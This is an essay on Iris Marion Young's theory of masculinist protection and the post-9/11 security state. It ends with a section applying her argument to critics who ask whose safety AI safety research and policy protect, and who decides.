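# Iris Marion Young's logic of masculinist protection and the critique of AI safety as paternalism

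## How Young explains obedience to a protector

The logic of masculinist protection, a concept in feminist political theory, is a way of thinking in which a protector's care and courage justify his authority over the people he protects. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young set it out in *The Logic of Masculinist Protection* (2003), an essay about the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She argues that leaders who present themselves as guardians of a frightened population put citizens in the position of wives and children in a patriarchal household, and that citizens often accept this position willingly.

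Young taught political science at the University of Chicago and wrote mostly about justice, democracy and the standing of disadvantaged groups. She died in August 2006, aged 57. Risse (2011), reviewing her posthumous *Responsibility for Justice*, recalled that she thought about such matters as "a concerned citizen who also is a teacher and writer". The 2003 essay fits that description, since she wrote it while the events were unfolding. It first appeared in *Signs*, a journal of feminist scholarship, and the philosopher Marilyn Friedman reprinted it in her collection *Women and Citizenship* (2005). Young also wrote a shorter companion for the philosophy journal *Hypatia*, *Feminist Reactions to the Contemporary Security Regime* (2003), whose abstract calls masculinist protection "an apparently benign form of male domination". In most of the argument, Young tries to explain how domination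 can look benign, even to the people living under it.

### Gender as a way of reading events

Young rejects the view, common in writing on gender and war, that states run by men are quick to fight because men are aggressive and women are peaceable. She thinks these generalizations about men and women do not hold up, and that even if they did, the traits of individuals would not so readily explain the behavior of armies and ministries.

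Young uses gender to interpret how people understand events. People draw on familiar images, such as the father at the door and the family safe behind him, to work out what is happening to their country and what they ought to do about it. Her argument depends only on people recognizing these roles, not on how most men behave. Anyone can therefore occupy either role. A woman can govern as a protector, and male citizens are among the protected under a president who speaks like the head of a household.

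Young thought protection was one of several such patterns. In *Modernity, Emancipatory Values, and Power* (2006), her reply to the sociologists Julia Adams and Ann Shola Orloff, she wrote that society "exhibits multiple logics of gender" and that one of her purposes had been to complicate the idea of a gender lens.

Young's evidence consists of political rhetoric, new laws and a reading of Thomas Hobbes, and she does not measure how many Americans saw their government as a kind of father. Her essay can therefore explain why an appeal to protection works on people when it does, but not how often it works.

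### The protector's household

Young started from the work of Judith Stiehm, a political scientist who wrote in 1982 about protectors and the protected in military life. Stiehm mostly took the masculine role of protector for granted, and Young wanted to describe that role explicitly.

The pattern starts with "bad" men outside the home who might rob the household or assault the women in it. Nobody inside can tell which strangers they are. The "good" man keeps watch, is suspicious on his family's behalf, and will fight to protect them if he has to. Young points out that he can show his goodness only if bad men exist, or if everyone believes they do. The danger may be real, but his standing rises with the household's fear, so he has little reason to play it down.

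The protector takes the risks, so he also claims the right to decide what safety requires, including who goes out, when, and with whom. On this reasoning, a household under threat cannot risk arguing about what to do. Stiehm had already noticed that protectors often try to control their dependents' lives to protect them better.

A man's willingness to risk his life for his family is a good reason to thank him. It is much less clear why it should make him a good judge of danger, or why the others should have no say over precautions they have to live with. In Young's account, the woman obeys him out of gratitude. She admires her protector rather than fears him, and she feels valued because he is willing to face danger for her. Deferring to his judgment seems to her a fair return. Over time she may also come to depend on his judgment, because she gets little practice at assessing danger herself.

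Young explains what happens to a woman who declines protection by drawing on the division of women into "good" and "bad", which feminists had long written about. The good woman stays loyal to a father or husband and accepts his view of what her safety requires. The bad woman has no man willing to protect her, or she turns protection down because she wants to run her own life. Other men may then treat her as fair game, and the protector will not stop them. The arrangement therefore contains a threat, which the protector may never have to state.

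Young does not claim that most modern families work like this, but she gives the familiar example of a father who fears what men might do to his teenage daughter and so controls where she goes. He is governing her even if he loves her and is right about some of the men.

### Why kindness hides power

Feminist theorists had more often described men in harsher terms. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, for instance, described men as dominating women for their own gratification and harassing them to keep them in their place. Young agreed that this account captures a good deal about male-dominated institutions, but she thought it left out the chivalrous man, who rules even though he wants nothing for himself.

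She illustrates the difference with two readings of Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who asked what life would be like without government. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Carole Pateman reads him as describing a conquest in which strong men overpower women who have small children to look after, keep them as servants, and so found the patriarchal family. Young offers a gentler reading of the same material. Even if men and women come together out of attraction and love their children, they still have reason to fear strangers. If the men then specialize in fighting, they will also claim the right to give orders, because someone has to organize the defense. Both accounts end with a man in charge of a household, but how he gained that power is easier to see in Pateman's.

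Young borrows from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "pastoral power" to mean power exercised through care and guidance, as by a priest over a parish. This power feels gentle to both the priest and the parishioners, but that does not weaken its influence on what the parishioners do. If Young is right that protection works the same way, a critic who looks for selfishness or cruelty in rulers will miss this power, since the rulers may be neither selfish nor cruel. Their good intentions show very little about whether their power is legitimate.

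The nearest everyday word for this is paternalism, which in philosophy means interfering with people's choices without their consent, for their own good. Young uses the adjective for the kind of state she describes. But her account differs from paternalism in the strict sense because her protector largely wins people's consent. Much of what governments do for security also restricts some people for the sake of others. For example, officials who jail a foreign student without charge may well tell everyone else that it is for their protection, but they are not doing it for the student's good.

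### From the household to the state

Young also uses Hobbes to move from the family to politics, because he based his theory of government on fear. In *Leviathan* (1651), people without a common ruler live in constant insecurity. Most of their neighbors may be harmless, but nobody can tell which ones might be greedy or violent, so it is prudent for everyone to arm and sometimes to strike first. Each precaution makes the neighbors more afraid. Joining forces with other families does not help for long, since rivals can form a larger alliance and allies can fall out with one another.

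In Hobbes's covenant, everyone agrees with everyone else to hand over their powers of attack and defense to a sovereign. The sovereign can be one person or an assembly, but it must have a single will, because divided power would bring back the disputes the covenant was meant to end. The sovereign decides what peace and security require and may act before any danger has appeared. This includes supervising opinion, because quarrels about doctrine can grow into civil war.

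Young reads this as the household pattern on a larger scale. The men who protected their households give up that role to a single protector and become dependents, as their wives and children were. Young calls the protector's position "superior authority" and the dependents' position "grateful dependency". According to the review of *Women and Citizenship* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her point is that women are disproportionately the subordinate citizens, since fewer of them hold positions of authority, but most men are subordinate too.

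Young thinks that patriotism supports the security state in the same way that a wife's gratitude and admiration support her husband. When their country is attacked, citizens feel united and support the leaders who have sworn to defend it. People who criticize those leaders are then seen as ungrateful, which is considered worse than putting everyone's safety at risk. This is why Young describes the consent of the protected as active. They take part in their own loss of freedom, out of solidarity with one another, rather than just tolerating it.

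### The security state and its bargain

Young calls a state of this kind a security state. Its rulers subject citizens to arbitrary surveillance, search or detention, repress criticism, and justify both as protection. It wages war abroad (her essay closes with the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001) and hunts for enemies among its own population. Earlier feminist writers on security had concentrated on relations between states, and Young wanted to give more attention to what the security state does at home.

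One of Young's examples was the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on October 26, 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Only one senator had voted against it. The act widened the government's powers to search, monitor communications and obtain records, and Young objected above all that it weakened the courts' ability to check how officials used those powers. Officials also questioned and detained large numbers of people, many of them immigrants. They held hundreds without charge, and few of these detainees could see a lawyer. Young saw the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 by merging twenty-two agencies, as part of the same shift of power to the executive.

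None of this required a coup or much secrecy. The government was offering citizens what one can call the protection bargain, in which they give up some freedom and the right to hold leaders to account, and in return the leaders promise to keep them safe. Young asks whether this is a good deal.

Young first draws on a comparison by the philosopher Susan Rae Peterson, who in 1977 likened the state's treatment of women to a protection racket. Gangsters sell a shopkeeper protection from other gangs and wreck his shop if he refuses to pay, so he is most in danger from his protectors. Peterson thought that laws and policies worked in a similar way when they assumed that a good woman lives under a man's guidance. In her view, the state left women who wanted to be independent exposed to male violence, often from the men who were supposed to protect them.

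Another essay in *Women and Citizenship*, by Sandra Bartky, gives the comparison some support. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bartky looked at women who go to court for protection from violent partners. She found that the legal system itself intimidates them, and that many withdraw their complaints and go back to the men who beat them.

Young extends the comparison to everyone who lives under a security state. Citizens who accept the state's protection, pay their taxes and obey may fare well. If they protest, or if officials decide that they look like the enemy, the state can use against them the apparatus it built against outsiders. The comparison is a little too strong in one respect, because a racketeer usually creates the danger he charges for, whereas the hijackers of September 11 were real and had killed thousands of people. But the racket as Peterson and Young describe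 it depends on what the protector does to those who refuse him, not on whether he invented the threat. He can treat them just as badly when the outside danger is real.

Young argues that the bargain is a bad one for two reasons. First, she saw little evidence that the government's measures had made Americans or anyone else safer. She was writing in 2003, when the policies were hardly two years old, and a defender of them could reasonably have asked her to wait before judging. Second, she argues that the bargain creates a subordinate kind of citizenship that is incompatible with democracy, and would do so even if it made people safer.

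According to Young, the Hobbesian argument that equal standing is worth little to people who are dead succeeds only if human relations are always on the verge of violence, only an authority that tolerates no division or dissent can keep the peace, and security outranks every other value. She thinks democrats have good grounds to doubt all three claims. They agree that keeping people safe is one of the main jobs of government but deny that it takes unquestioning obedience.

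### Five questions about any security measure

It would be easy to take this for an argument against security measures as such, and Young took care to rule that out. She thought that American airports had arguably been too lax before the attacks, and she welcomed more thorough screening. What she asks about a measure is how it distributes power between officials and citizens:

- How much power do officials have?
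- How much freedom do citizens keep?
- How fair are the procedures?
- How well do officials follow due process, the legal steps that the state owes a person before it acts against her?
- How easily can citizens review what officials decide and do, and hold them to account?

An airport metal detector does fairly well by these standards. It gives the guard a narrow power and takes a few minutes, and everyone in line goes through the same check in public view. Detention without charge does badly by all of them. An official can take away all of a person's freedom without explaining the suspicion behind it, and without a lawyer or a hearing, it is very hard to find out whether the official was wrong. Many measures fall in between. A secret no-fly list might not affect most travelers but still leave the few people on it with no way to get off.

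Young's questions don't set a standard for acceptable answers. They also don't cover how great the danger is or whether the measure reduces it, which officials will want to discuss first. Someone who believes the danger is extreme can accept all of Young's questions and still think poor answers are tolerable for a while. But Young can fairly demand that the claim of extreme danger be open to challenge, because under the logic of protection the protector assesses the danger and gains authority when he judges it to be severe.

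### Help without subordination

Young's alternative to the bargain of obedience for protection starts by giving up the promise of complete safety. No state can keep that promise, and she thought citizens should distrust leaders who make it. People can still expect their government to identify and reduce risks, but they should not have to submit to it in return.

She takes the principle behind this from feminist theorists of care, chiefly Eva Feder Kittay and Joan Tronto. An old and widespread ideal holds that a full citizen is self-sufficient. On that view, people who need help (a disabled person, say, or a mother on welfare) have lost part of their claim to equality, and it seems natural that whoever supports them should also direct their lives. The care theorists reject this ideal because everyone needs care at some stage of life and most people do better with support at every stage. Needing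 help therefore cannot make someone a lesser citizen. A person who receives help should keep her right to choose how she lives and be free to criticize the help itself.

Young extends the idea of social support to include security. A public body that guards people against attack provides something they need and mostly cannot provide alone, much as a hospital does. A hospital patient keeps her vote and may refuse a treatment or complain about the surgeon. By the same reasoning, relying on the police and the army gives nobody the right to rule citizens, who keep their rights to move freely, to protest and to hold those in charge to account.

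This leaves open who does the protecting. Young takes up Stiehm's suggestion that a democracy should replace the protector and the protected with a single role, the defender. Citizens would then be equally exposed to violence and equally responsible for the force their society uses. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found her treatment of this idea too brief and wondered whether the citizen-defender might also carry a masculinist element. The doubt seems justified, and Young's own argument about care strengthens it. If people are equal because they share in the defense, those who cannot defend anybody, including the severely disabled people at the center of Kittay's work, again need someone else's protection.

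## War to save others, and the dispute over Young's argument

Citizens of a security state who accept protection at home can also come to see themselves as protectors abroad, because their country is powerful and other people are in danger. Young thought this had happened to Americans in the autumn of 2001, when their government began to present the war in Afghanistan as a rescue of Afghan women.

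The change of role makes the protection bargain easier to accept. A citizen who has little say over surveillance or detention at home can still feel strong by identifying with her country's army. Leaders gain too, since a man who risks his life for strangers looks more selfless than one who guards his own family. The strangers take the wife's place in the household. People expect them to be grateful and seldom ask whether or how they want to be saved.

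### From self-defense to rescue

American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, 2001. In *The President's Radio Address* six days later, President Bush (2001) gave self-defense as the reason. He had warned the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed most of the country, to turn over the terrorists they sheltered, and they had not done so.

On November 17, Laura Bush gave the weekly address in her husband's place (*Radio Address by Mrs. Bush*, 2001). She said the Taliban barred Afghan women from working outside the home or going out alone, and threatened to pull out their fingernails for wearing nail polish. She denied that this was legitimate religious practice and pointed out that women made important contributions in most of the Islamic world. She added that because of recent military gains, Afghan women were no longer prisoners in their homes, and that the fight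 against terrorism was also "a fight for the rights and dignity of women."

She also argued from self-defense. She said Afghanistan showed "the world the terrorists would like to impose on the rest of us," so the same men threatened Afghan women and American families. She then turned to Thanksgiving, when Americans would be "holding our families even closer." The speech illustrates Young's household pattern very well. The fact that a woman gave it also fits Young's view of gender, since Young thought anyone could speak as a protector.

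The administration planned the broadcast as an event. According to the White House (2001), earlier first ladies had only taken part in such addresses, and the State Department released a report, *The Taliban's War Against Women* (2001), on the same day. CNN's *Laura Bush Delivers Radio Address* (2001) introduced the speech as the first shot in a public relations battle. But by then the war was almost six weeks old and the Taliban had lost Kabul, so the speech cannot have persuaded Americans to start it. At most it helped to justify a war already under way, or to influence what came next. The campaign did aim to make women's rights a priority for the next Afghan government, according to the Associated Press' *First lady speaks on Afghan women*.

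The Associated Press also reported Amnesty International's complaint that the Northern Alliance, the Afghan force the United States was helping, had itself committed "heinous abuses" against women. Laura Bush spoke only of the terrorists and the Taliban, and allies accused of such abuses do not fit easily into a story about good men who protect women from bad men.

Young considered the appeal to women's rights cynical, because neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had shown much concern for Afghan women before the war. Her argument doesn't require the appeal to be cynical, though, since a government that sincerely wanted to free Afghan women could still have treated them as dependents.

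Laura Bush also said that the people of Afghanistan, especially women, were rejoicing. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) observe in *A Matter of Principle* that American officials regularly claim that local populations welcome their interventions, which implies a powerful moral justification for war. But joy at the Taliban's retreat does not amount to consent to the intervention. A woman can be delighted that the Taliban have fled and still have opposed the bombing, or want the foreign soldiers to leave.

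### When feminists become protectors

In the late 1990s, the Feminist Majority Foundation, an American women's rights organization, had campaigned against what it called gender apartheid in Afghanistan and urged the American government not to recognize the Taliban. Young agreed that the Taliban deserved condemnation, but she objected that Western campaigners tended to see Afghan women mainly as victims whom they had to save. She argued that this left the campaigners with no principled way to distance themselves from the government when it offered to save those women by military force.

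A feminist can take on the protector's role without wanting power over anyone, simply by assuming that she knows what other women need and that they cannot get it without her. Young drew on scholars who had studied how Western women write about women elsewhere. Chandra Talpade Mohanty had argued in the 1980s, in *Under Western Eyes*, that Western feminist scholarship often treated "third world women" as a single group defined by its suffering. Such scholarship, she argued, ignored differences of class, religion and politics among these women and allowed Western readers to think of themselves, by contrast, as educated, modern and free.

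Uma Narayan asked why Western audiences blame culture for some violence but not other violence. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) she compared the murder of Indian wives over dowry with the killing of American women by their partners. She judged the two problems to be roughly similar in size, but Americans readily blamed Indian culture for the dowry murders and rarely blamed their own for the killings in the United States. Concern for distant women can thus make people see violence against women in their own country as private misfortunes.

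Antoinette Burton also showed a precedent from the British Empire in *Burdens of History* (1994). Victorian and Edwardian feminists described Indian women as helpless and cited their own supposed duty toward them as a reason to be given the vote. While fighting their own subordination, these feminists helped make imperial rule look benevolent.

Treating Afghan women as equals would have meant at least finding out what they wanted and noticing that they disagreed with one another. The Revolutionary Association of the Women of Afghanistan, which ran secret schools for girls under the Taliban, wanted the regime gone but condemned the American bombing in October 2001. Other Afghan women welcomed the invasion. Outsiders can also ask Afghans directly, as Becvar, Carpenter and colleagues did after the Taliban returned to power in 2021. They surveyed a random sample of adult Afghan internet users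 and found significant support for women's rights as a national priority, even among many men and women aligned with the Taliban. People with internet access are not typical of the country, but the result is hard to reconcile with the image of silent women surrounded by uniformly hostile men.

Young warns about the terms of outside help and who sets them, but this is not a case for leaving people alone. Some people in danger want a foreign army to come, and ignoring their request would be another way of not taking them seriously.

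### Speeches as evidence

Two feminist sociologists, Julia Adams and Ann Shola Orloff, made the main critique of Young's essay in *Defending Modernity?*, published in *Politics & Gender* in 2005. Young replied in the same journal.

Adams and Orloff's complaint about evidence has held up best. They say that Young infers how a state works from its leaders' speeches and has no evidence that the public responded to them. The first part is a little unfair, because Young also discussed the PATRIOT Act and the detention of immigrants. But these show what officials did, and she still has to connect their actions to the image of the protecting father. The Clinton administration had asked Congress for some of the act's powers, such as broader wiretapping authority, in the mid-1990s. A historian could explain a good part of the act by these earlier requests and a sudden opportunity to grant them.

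Young answered the criticism about the public's response by saying that a short essay cannot carry out a whole research program. This is a fair defense, but in making it she concedes the gap, which matters because so much of her argument is about what citizens feel. Gallup measured Bush's approval at 90 percent in late September 2001. That is consistent with the gratitude she describes, but people might also approve of a president because they are angry and want revenge, or because they think he is doing a good job.

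Adams and Orloff also raise a related objection, that Young provides no method for telling one cultural logic from another. One listener might have heard Laura Bush invoking the protective household, while another might have heard an appeal to universal human rights, since she also spoke of "our common humanity." Young's own point that society has several logics of gender makes the problem harder, because an interpreter then has to show which of them applied.

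Researchers can test whether the household pattern influences people. If it does, people should react more strongly to a danger that fits the pattern than to a comparable danger that doesn't.

### Later experiments

In *Sexual violence, gendered protection and support for intervention*, Agerberg and Kreft (2023) used survey experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden to compare support for international intervention in conflicts with different types of violence. Support was highest where sexual violence was widespread. They attribute this to a norm of protecting women that rests on benevolent sexism, the psychologists' term for a warm view of women as pure, weak and in need of men's protection.

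To test whether people simply regard sexual violence as worse than other violence, Agerberg and Kreft examined why the type of violence affected support for intervention. In the American and British samples, people's gendered ideas about victims and their belief in a responsibility to protect civilians explained part of the link. A follow-up experiment in the United States gave further evidence for the role of the protection norm. This is fairly good evidence for the outward half of Young's argument, at least in the two countries that led the invasion of Afghanistan.

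The evidence on how people respond to danger at home is more mixed. McMahon and Kahn (2018), in *When Sexism Leads to Racism*, found that news of crime and danger increased the desire to protect women, particularly among White men. That desire was associated with a more negative view of immigration and, among White men only, with less support for policies that benefit racial minorities and more denial of racial bias in policing. The policing finding is close to what Young feared, since these men were more willing to think well of an institution that claims to protect people. But the threat did not make women in the study more supportive of the idea that men should protect them. Young's account depends on the protected as much as on the protector, and the study found no evidence that fear turns women into the grateful dependents she describes.

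A study of attitudes toward immigration gives some indirect support to her warning to feminists. Mainz (2026), in *Inclusion to exclude*, randomly assigned 3,118 American citizens to a control group or to a message in which a politician presented immigrants as a threat to gender equality or to women's safety. In the control group, people who favored immigration generally opposed mandatory integration courses and conditions on naturalization. Similar people who received the message were more willing to impose these requirements, even when the politician was a Republican.

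Experiments conducted so long afterward cannot show what Americans felt in 2001. They also leave largely untested Young's most important claim about the public, that people who feel protected will give up their right to hold leaders to account. To test it directly, researchers could vary whether a leader speaks as a protector or as an administrator, keep the threat and the policy the same, and ask people whether courts should still be able to review what the leader does.

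### Modernity and coercion

Adams and Orloff also call Young "antimodern." The charge has force only if modernity and emancipation go together, so that a feminist who attacks the modern state undermines the rights she depends on. Young denied that they necessarily do. The historical record supports her, since modern governments extended the vote to women and also built secret police forces and colonial administrations. The label is also odd because, when Young asks that a prisoner get a lawyer and a hearing, she is relying on legal protections that most people would count among the achievements of modern government.

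The objection about coercion is better. Adams and Orloff point out that every state has to coerce people, and think Young ignores this. A state that could not collect taxes or arrest a violent man would not protect anybody. Young replied that she accepts coercion under a democratic rule of law. Her comparison with a protection racket may have led to this misunderstanding, because a racketeer and a tax collector both punish people who won't pay. But a taxpayer can read the rules, dispute the bill in court and vote against the politicians who set the rate, while a racketeer's victim has none of these options.

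Since Young accepts coercion on these terms, the two sides disagree much less than they seemed to. Both think governments may use force. They still differ over how much control citizens must have over that force during an emergency, which Young's five questions do not settle.

### A real threat and a justified power

Finally, Adams and Orloff object that Young plays down a real threat. Young never denied the danger, and she wanted the government to act on it. But she wrote much more about how leaders use fear than about how serious the threat was. This weakens her claim that the new policies had not made people safer, because judging that claim requires some estimate of what would have happened without them.

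Young's objection to subordinate citizenship still holds, because a threat can be real without justifying power that nobody can hold to account. On September 11, aviation officials ordered all of the roughly 4,500 civilian aircraft over the United States to land. The order was drastic, and they gave it without waiting for a public debate. But the danger was real, everyone could see what they had done and why, and commercial flights began again within days. The threat was just as real when officials held immigrants for months without charge, but it doesn't follow that they were entitled to do so without a court reviewing each case.

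A real threat justifies unaccountable power only if accountability would make people less safe. Sometimes it would, since police who publish the names of suspects they are watching will catch fewer of them, and a pilot cannot wait for a hearing before landing. But these are reasons to keep particular facts secret or to review a decision afterward. A judge can examine a surveillance order in a closed courtroom, and a legislature can let an emergency power lapse unless it votes to renew it. Officials who want to avoid even these checks need to explain what harm the checks would do, not just how large the threat is.

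The two questions are connected in practice, because citizens often learn about a threat from the people who want more power to fight it. In 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration argued for invading Iraq largely by claiming that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Much of the intelligence was secret, so few people outside the government could check it. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. Adams and Orloff are right that a critic of the security state has to take threats seriously, but that includes checking whether a threat exists, which requires people who can see the evidence and do not answer to the protector.

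## Critics who ask whom AI safety protects and who decides

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a work applying Young's 2003 essay to AI safety at length. This is a little surprising, because people who work on AI safety often talk about protecting humanity, and their critics often ask who gave them that job. AI safety is the research and policy that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the public debate about it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

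Writers on AI mostly use parts of Young's work other than the logic of masculinist protection. *Justice and AI Fairness*, for example, discusses her alongside the philosopher John Rawls in relation to racist and sexist AI. Others draw on her later account of structural injustice, in which many people's ordinary actions add up to an unfair disadvantage that nobody intended. That account helps explain who loses out when a bank uses software to decide on loans, but it has much less to do with people who gain authority by keeping others safe.

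Several critics of AI safety make arguments closer to those in the 2003 essay, but none of them builds on it. The comparisons with Young below are therefore applications of her argument, and the critics might not accept them.

### The woman in Harris's example

On November 1, 2023, as Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on the subject. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) took Harris to be asking "safety for whom?" Wang, who does not cite Young, objects that people who worry about existential risk speak for all of humanity without ever specifying whom they mean. The objection borrows from feminist critics of logic, who ask who the subject S is when logicians write that S knows a proposition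 p.

Wang also shows that the answer affects what governments regulate. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety problem and called for independent audits. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. A model could be safe by either standard and fail the other. (The governor vetoed SB 1047 soon afterward.)

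Harris used "existential" in an everyday sense, to mean something that threatens to destroy one person's life as she knows it. Someone who fears extinction could agree with her about the woman and still think extinction is worse. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, quotes Harris as calling for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk," including threats to humanity as a whole, so she was not asking anyone to choose between the two kinds of harm.

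The man who threatens this woman is her partner, who in the household pattern Young describes should be guarding her against strangers. An official who looks for danger mainly from terrorists, rival states or runaway machines will overlook him. There may also be little data about him. At a panel held by Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research, the data scholar Catherine D'Ignazio said that producing data takes investment, and that people don't always care to know more about gender-based violence.

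### What safety researchers study

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure whose safety counts. They don't cite Young but draw on Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003, the year of Young's essay, that Western thought treats the white, well-off man as if he stood for all human beings. Silva and Oduro think "humanity" is used this way in AI safety, where harm counts as a catastrophe if it would reach this man but as bias if it falls mostly on Black people.

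They collected 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, and had a language model classify them by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11 percent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

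The zero is less striking than it looks, because Silva and Oduro's rules put most work on social bias in language models into the ethics category before they counted anything. They acknowledge this, so they also looked at the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category. Only three described racial harm as a safety issue. Some of the others were about harm caused by safety measures. For instance, researchers found that filters for toxic language can harm people who write in African American English, and they published this as ethics. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that the field developing measures to protect some people rarely treats the harm those measures do to others as part of its subject.

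Fear of extinction probably doesn't explain the neglect, though. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. More than a third described no harm at all. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, which may contain more work on catastrophes. But most of these conference papers were studies of models and contained little about the safety of Black people or of humanity.

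The companies' documents fit the criticism better. In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer lists the dangerous model abilities that would require it to add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Most have no threshold for discrimination. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale and requires an ethics committee to review it, and Cohere's, which includes discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use.

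A company could reply that the law already forbids much discrimination in hiring and housing, whereas few rules covered models that help people build weapons. That is a fair reason to write a separate document about weapons, but not to treat that document as a full account of safety.

### Does extinction distract from present harm?

Critics often add that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some people who focus on existential risk give them grounds for this criticism. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." This is true but proves very little, since a woman facing deepfake abuse needs help now.

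Torben Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), call this the Distraction Argument. It assumes that concern for one danger reduces concern for the other. Silva and Oduro's figures only weakly support that assumption. While safety research boomed, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213 a year, and their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Their share fell at the big technical conferences, where most engineers publish, so safety research may be crowding out some ethics work there. Even if it is, that would be a reason to fund both, and it would not make extinction any less likely.

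The other reply is to define safety widely. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias and work on catastrophes both belong to it. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also reports significant overlap in what the rival camps want. A wide definition spares people the insult of being told that their injury is not a safety problem. But someone still has to divide the money and decide which harms come first, and the definition doesn't settle who should do so.

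### Who decides for humanity

Cremer and Kemp, who both studied existential risk, raised this question in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They thought a small group with unusual values had come to dominate their field. They called its outlook the techno-utopian approach and identified three beliefs in it: that humans should develop into something better, that the best future contains the most total happiness, and that the distant future usually matters more than the present.

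Cremer and Kemp's best example is the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, later counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years, without major new technology, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Most people would probably not think they needed protection from the first.

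In the revised version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that researchers cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich donors support much of the work. One could argue that no research field is a random sample of humanity, and that this is acceptable while the researchers are only finding things out. But Cremer and Kemp note that the researchers' ideas had already reached a report by the UN Secretary-General and a British prime minister. Most of the people whom extinction would affect have not been born and cannot vote, which is a reason to give weight to their interests but does not give anyone in particular the right to speak for them.

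Cremer and Kemp come closest to Young when they discuss emergency powers. They too cite the PATRIOT Act, and they argue that greater fear makes it easier for governments to justify extreme measures, so a threat of extinction could justify almost anything. But they explain the danger through political institutions and research on disasters, without reference to gender. One study they cite found that more people died after natural disasters when governments had more emergency powers available, even allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. They also point to nuclear weapons, which led the United States to let the president alone order an attack that could kill millions.

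The critics' fear about existential risk is partly a prediction. They cite Bostrom's argument that a world in which small groups could easily destroy civilization might need surveillance of everyone. Bostrom was exploring what such a world would require, not recommending surveillance now, but an official who already wants surveillance could use his argument to justify it.

Some of these critics' objections are now dated. In 2021 they could complain that researchers rarely considered stopping a dangerous technology, but in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The critics' remedy, letting the public deliberate about which risks are worth taking, remains largely untried for existential risk.

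*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science*, made a related case. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. When they wrote, Britain was putting £100 million into a new AI taskforce, and companies were advertising their investment in safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the dominant technical research could not answer critical questions, and that doing so required a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They were concerned with what kind of expertise should set the agenda, and did not draw on Young's model of the household.

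Later developments were mixed. A workshop that Lazar helped organize at the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society concluded that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups. Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then, in 2025, the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias. At the conferences that Silva and Oduro examined, about 1 percent of safety papers studied people and 0.8 percent drew on systems in use. These figures suggest that most researchers carried on much as before.

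### Threats and risks in American policy

Young's protector needs a bad man outside the household to guard against. Scholars of international relations study something similar called securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), who don't cite Young, looked for securitization in 25 American texts: government documents, statements by scientists and other experts, and press articles.

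They labeled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation," and recorded how often each appeared and which appeared together. In what they call threat-based talk, a speaker names an enemy, demands haste and justifies unusual steps such as secrecy. In risk-based talk, the harm may come from many sources, and the speaker proposes precautions that regulators can manage.

Two government texts differ in how much attention they give to militarization and regulation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in a 2019 report. Militarization accounted for 10.7 percent of the report's coded passages and regulation for 3.3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.6 percent and regulation for 20.3 percent.

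The scientists mostly spoke of danger to humanity as a whole. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based. This seems doubtful, because the statement contains no mention of an enemy or call for a particular measure, and governments handle pandemics largely through ordinary health agencies.

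Twenty-five hand-picked texts are too few to describe American policy in general. Word counts also cannot show that anyone believed the officials or gave up any rights as a result, a gap that Adams and Orloff found in Young's argument. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which employs the authors, funded the study and has some interest in its conclusion that governments should take such risks seriously through normal policy.

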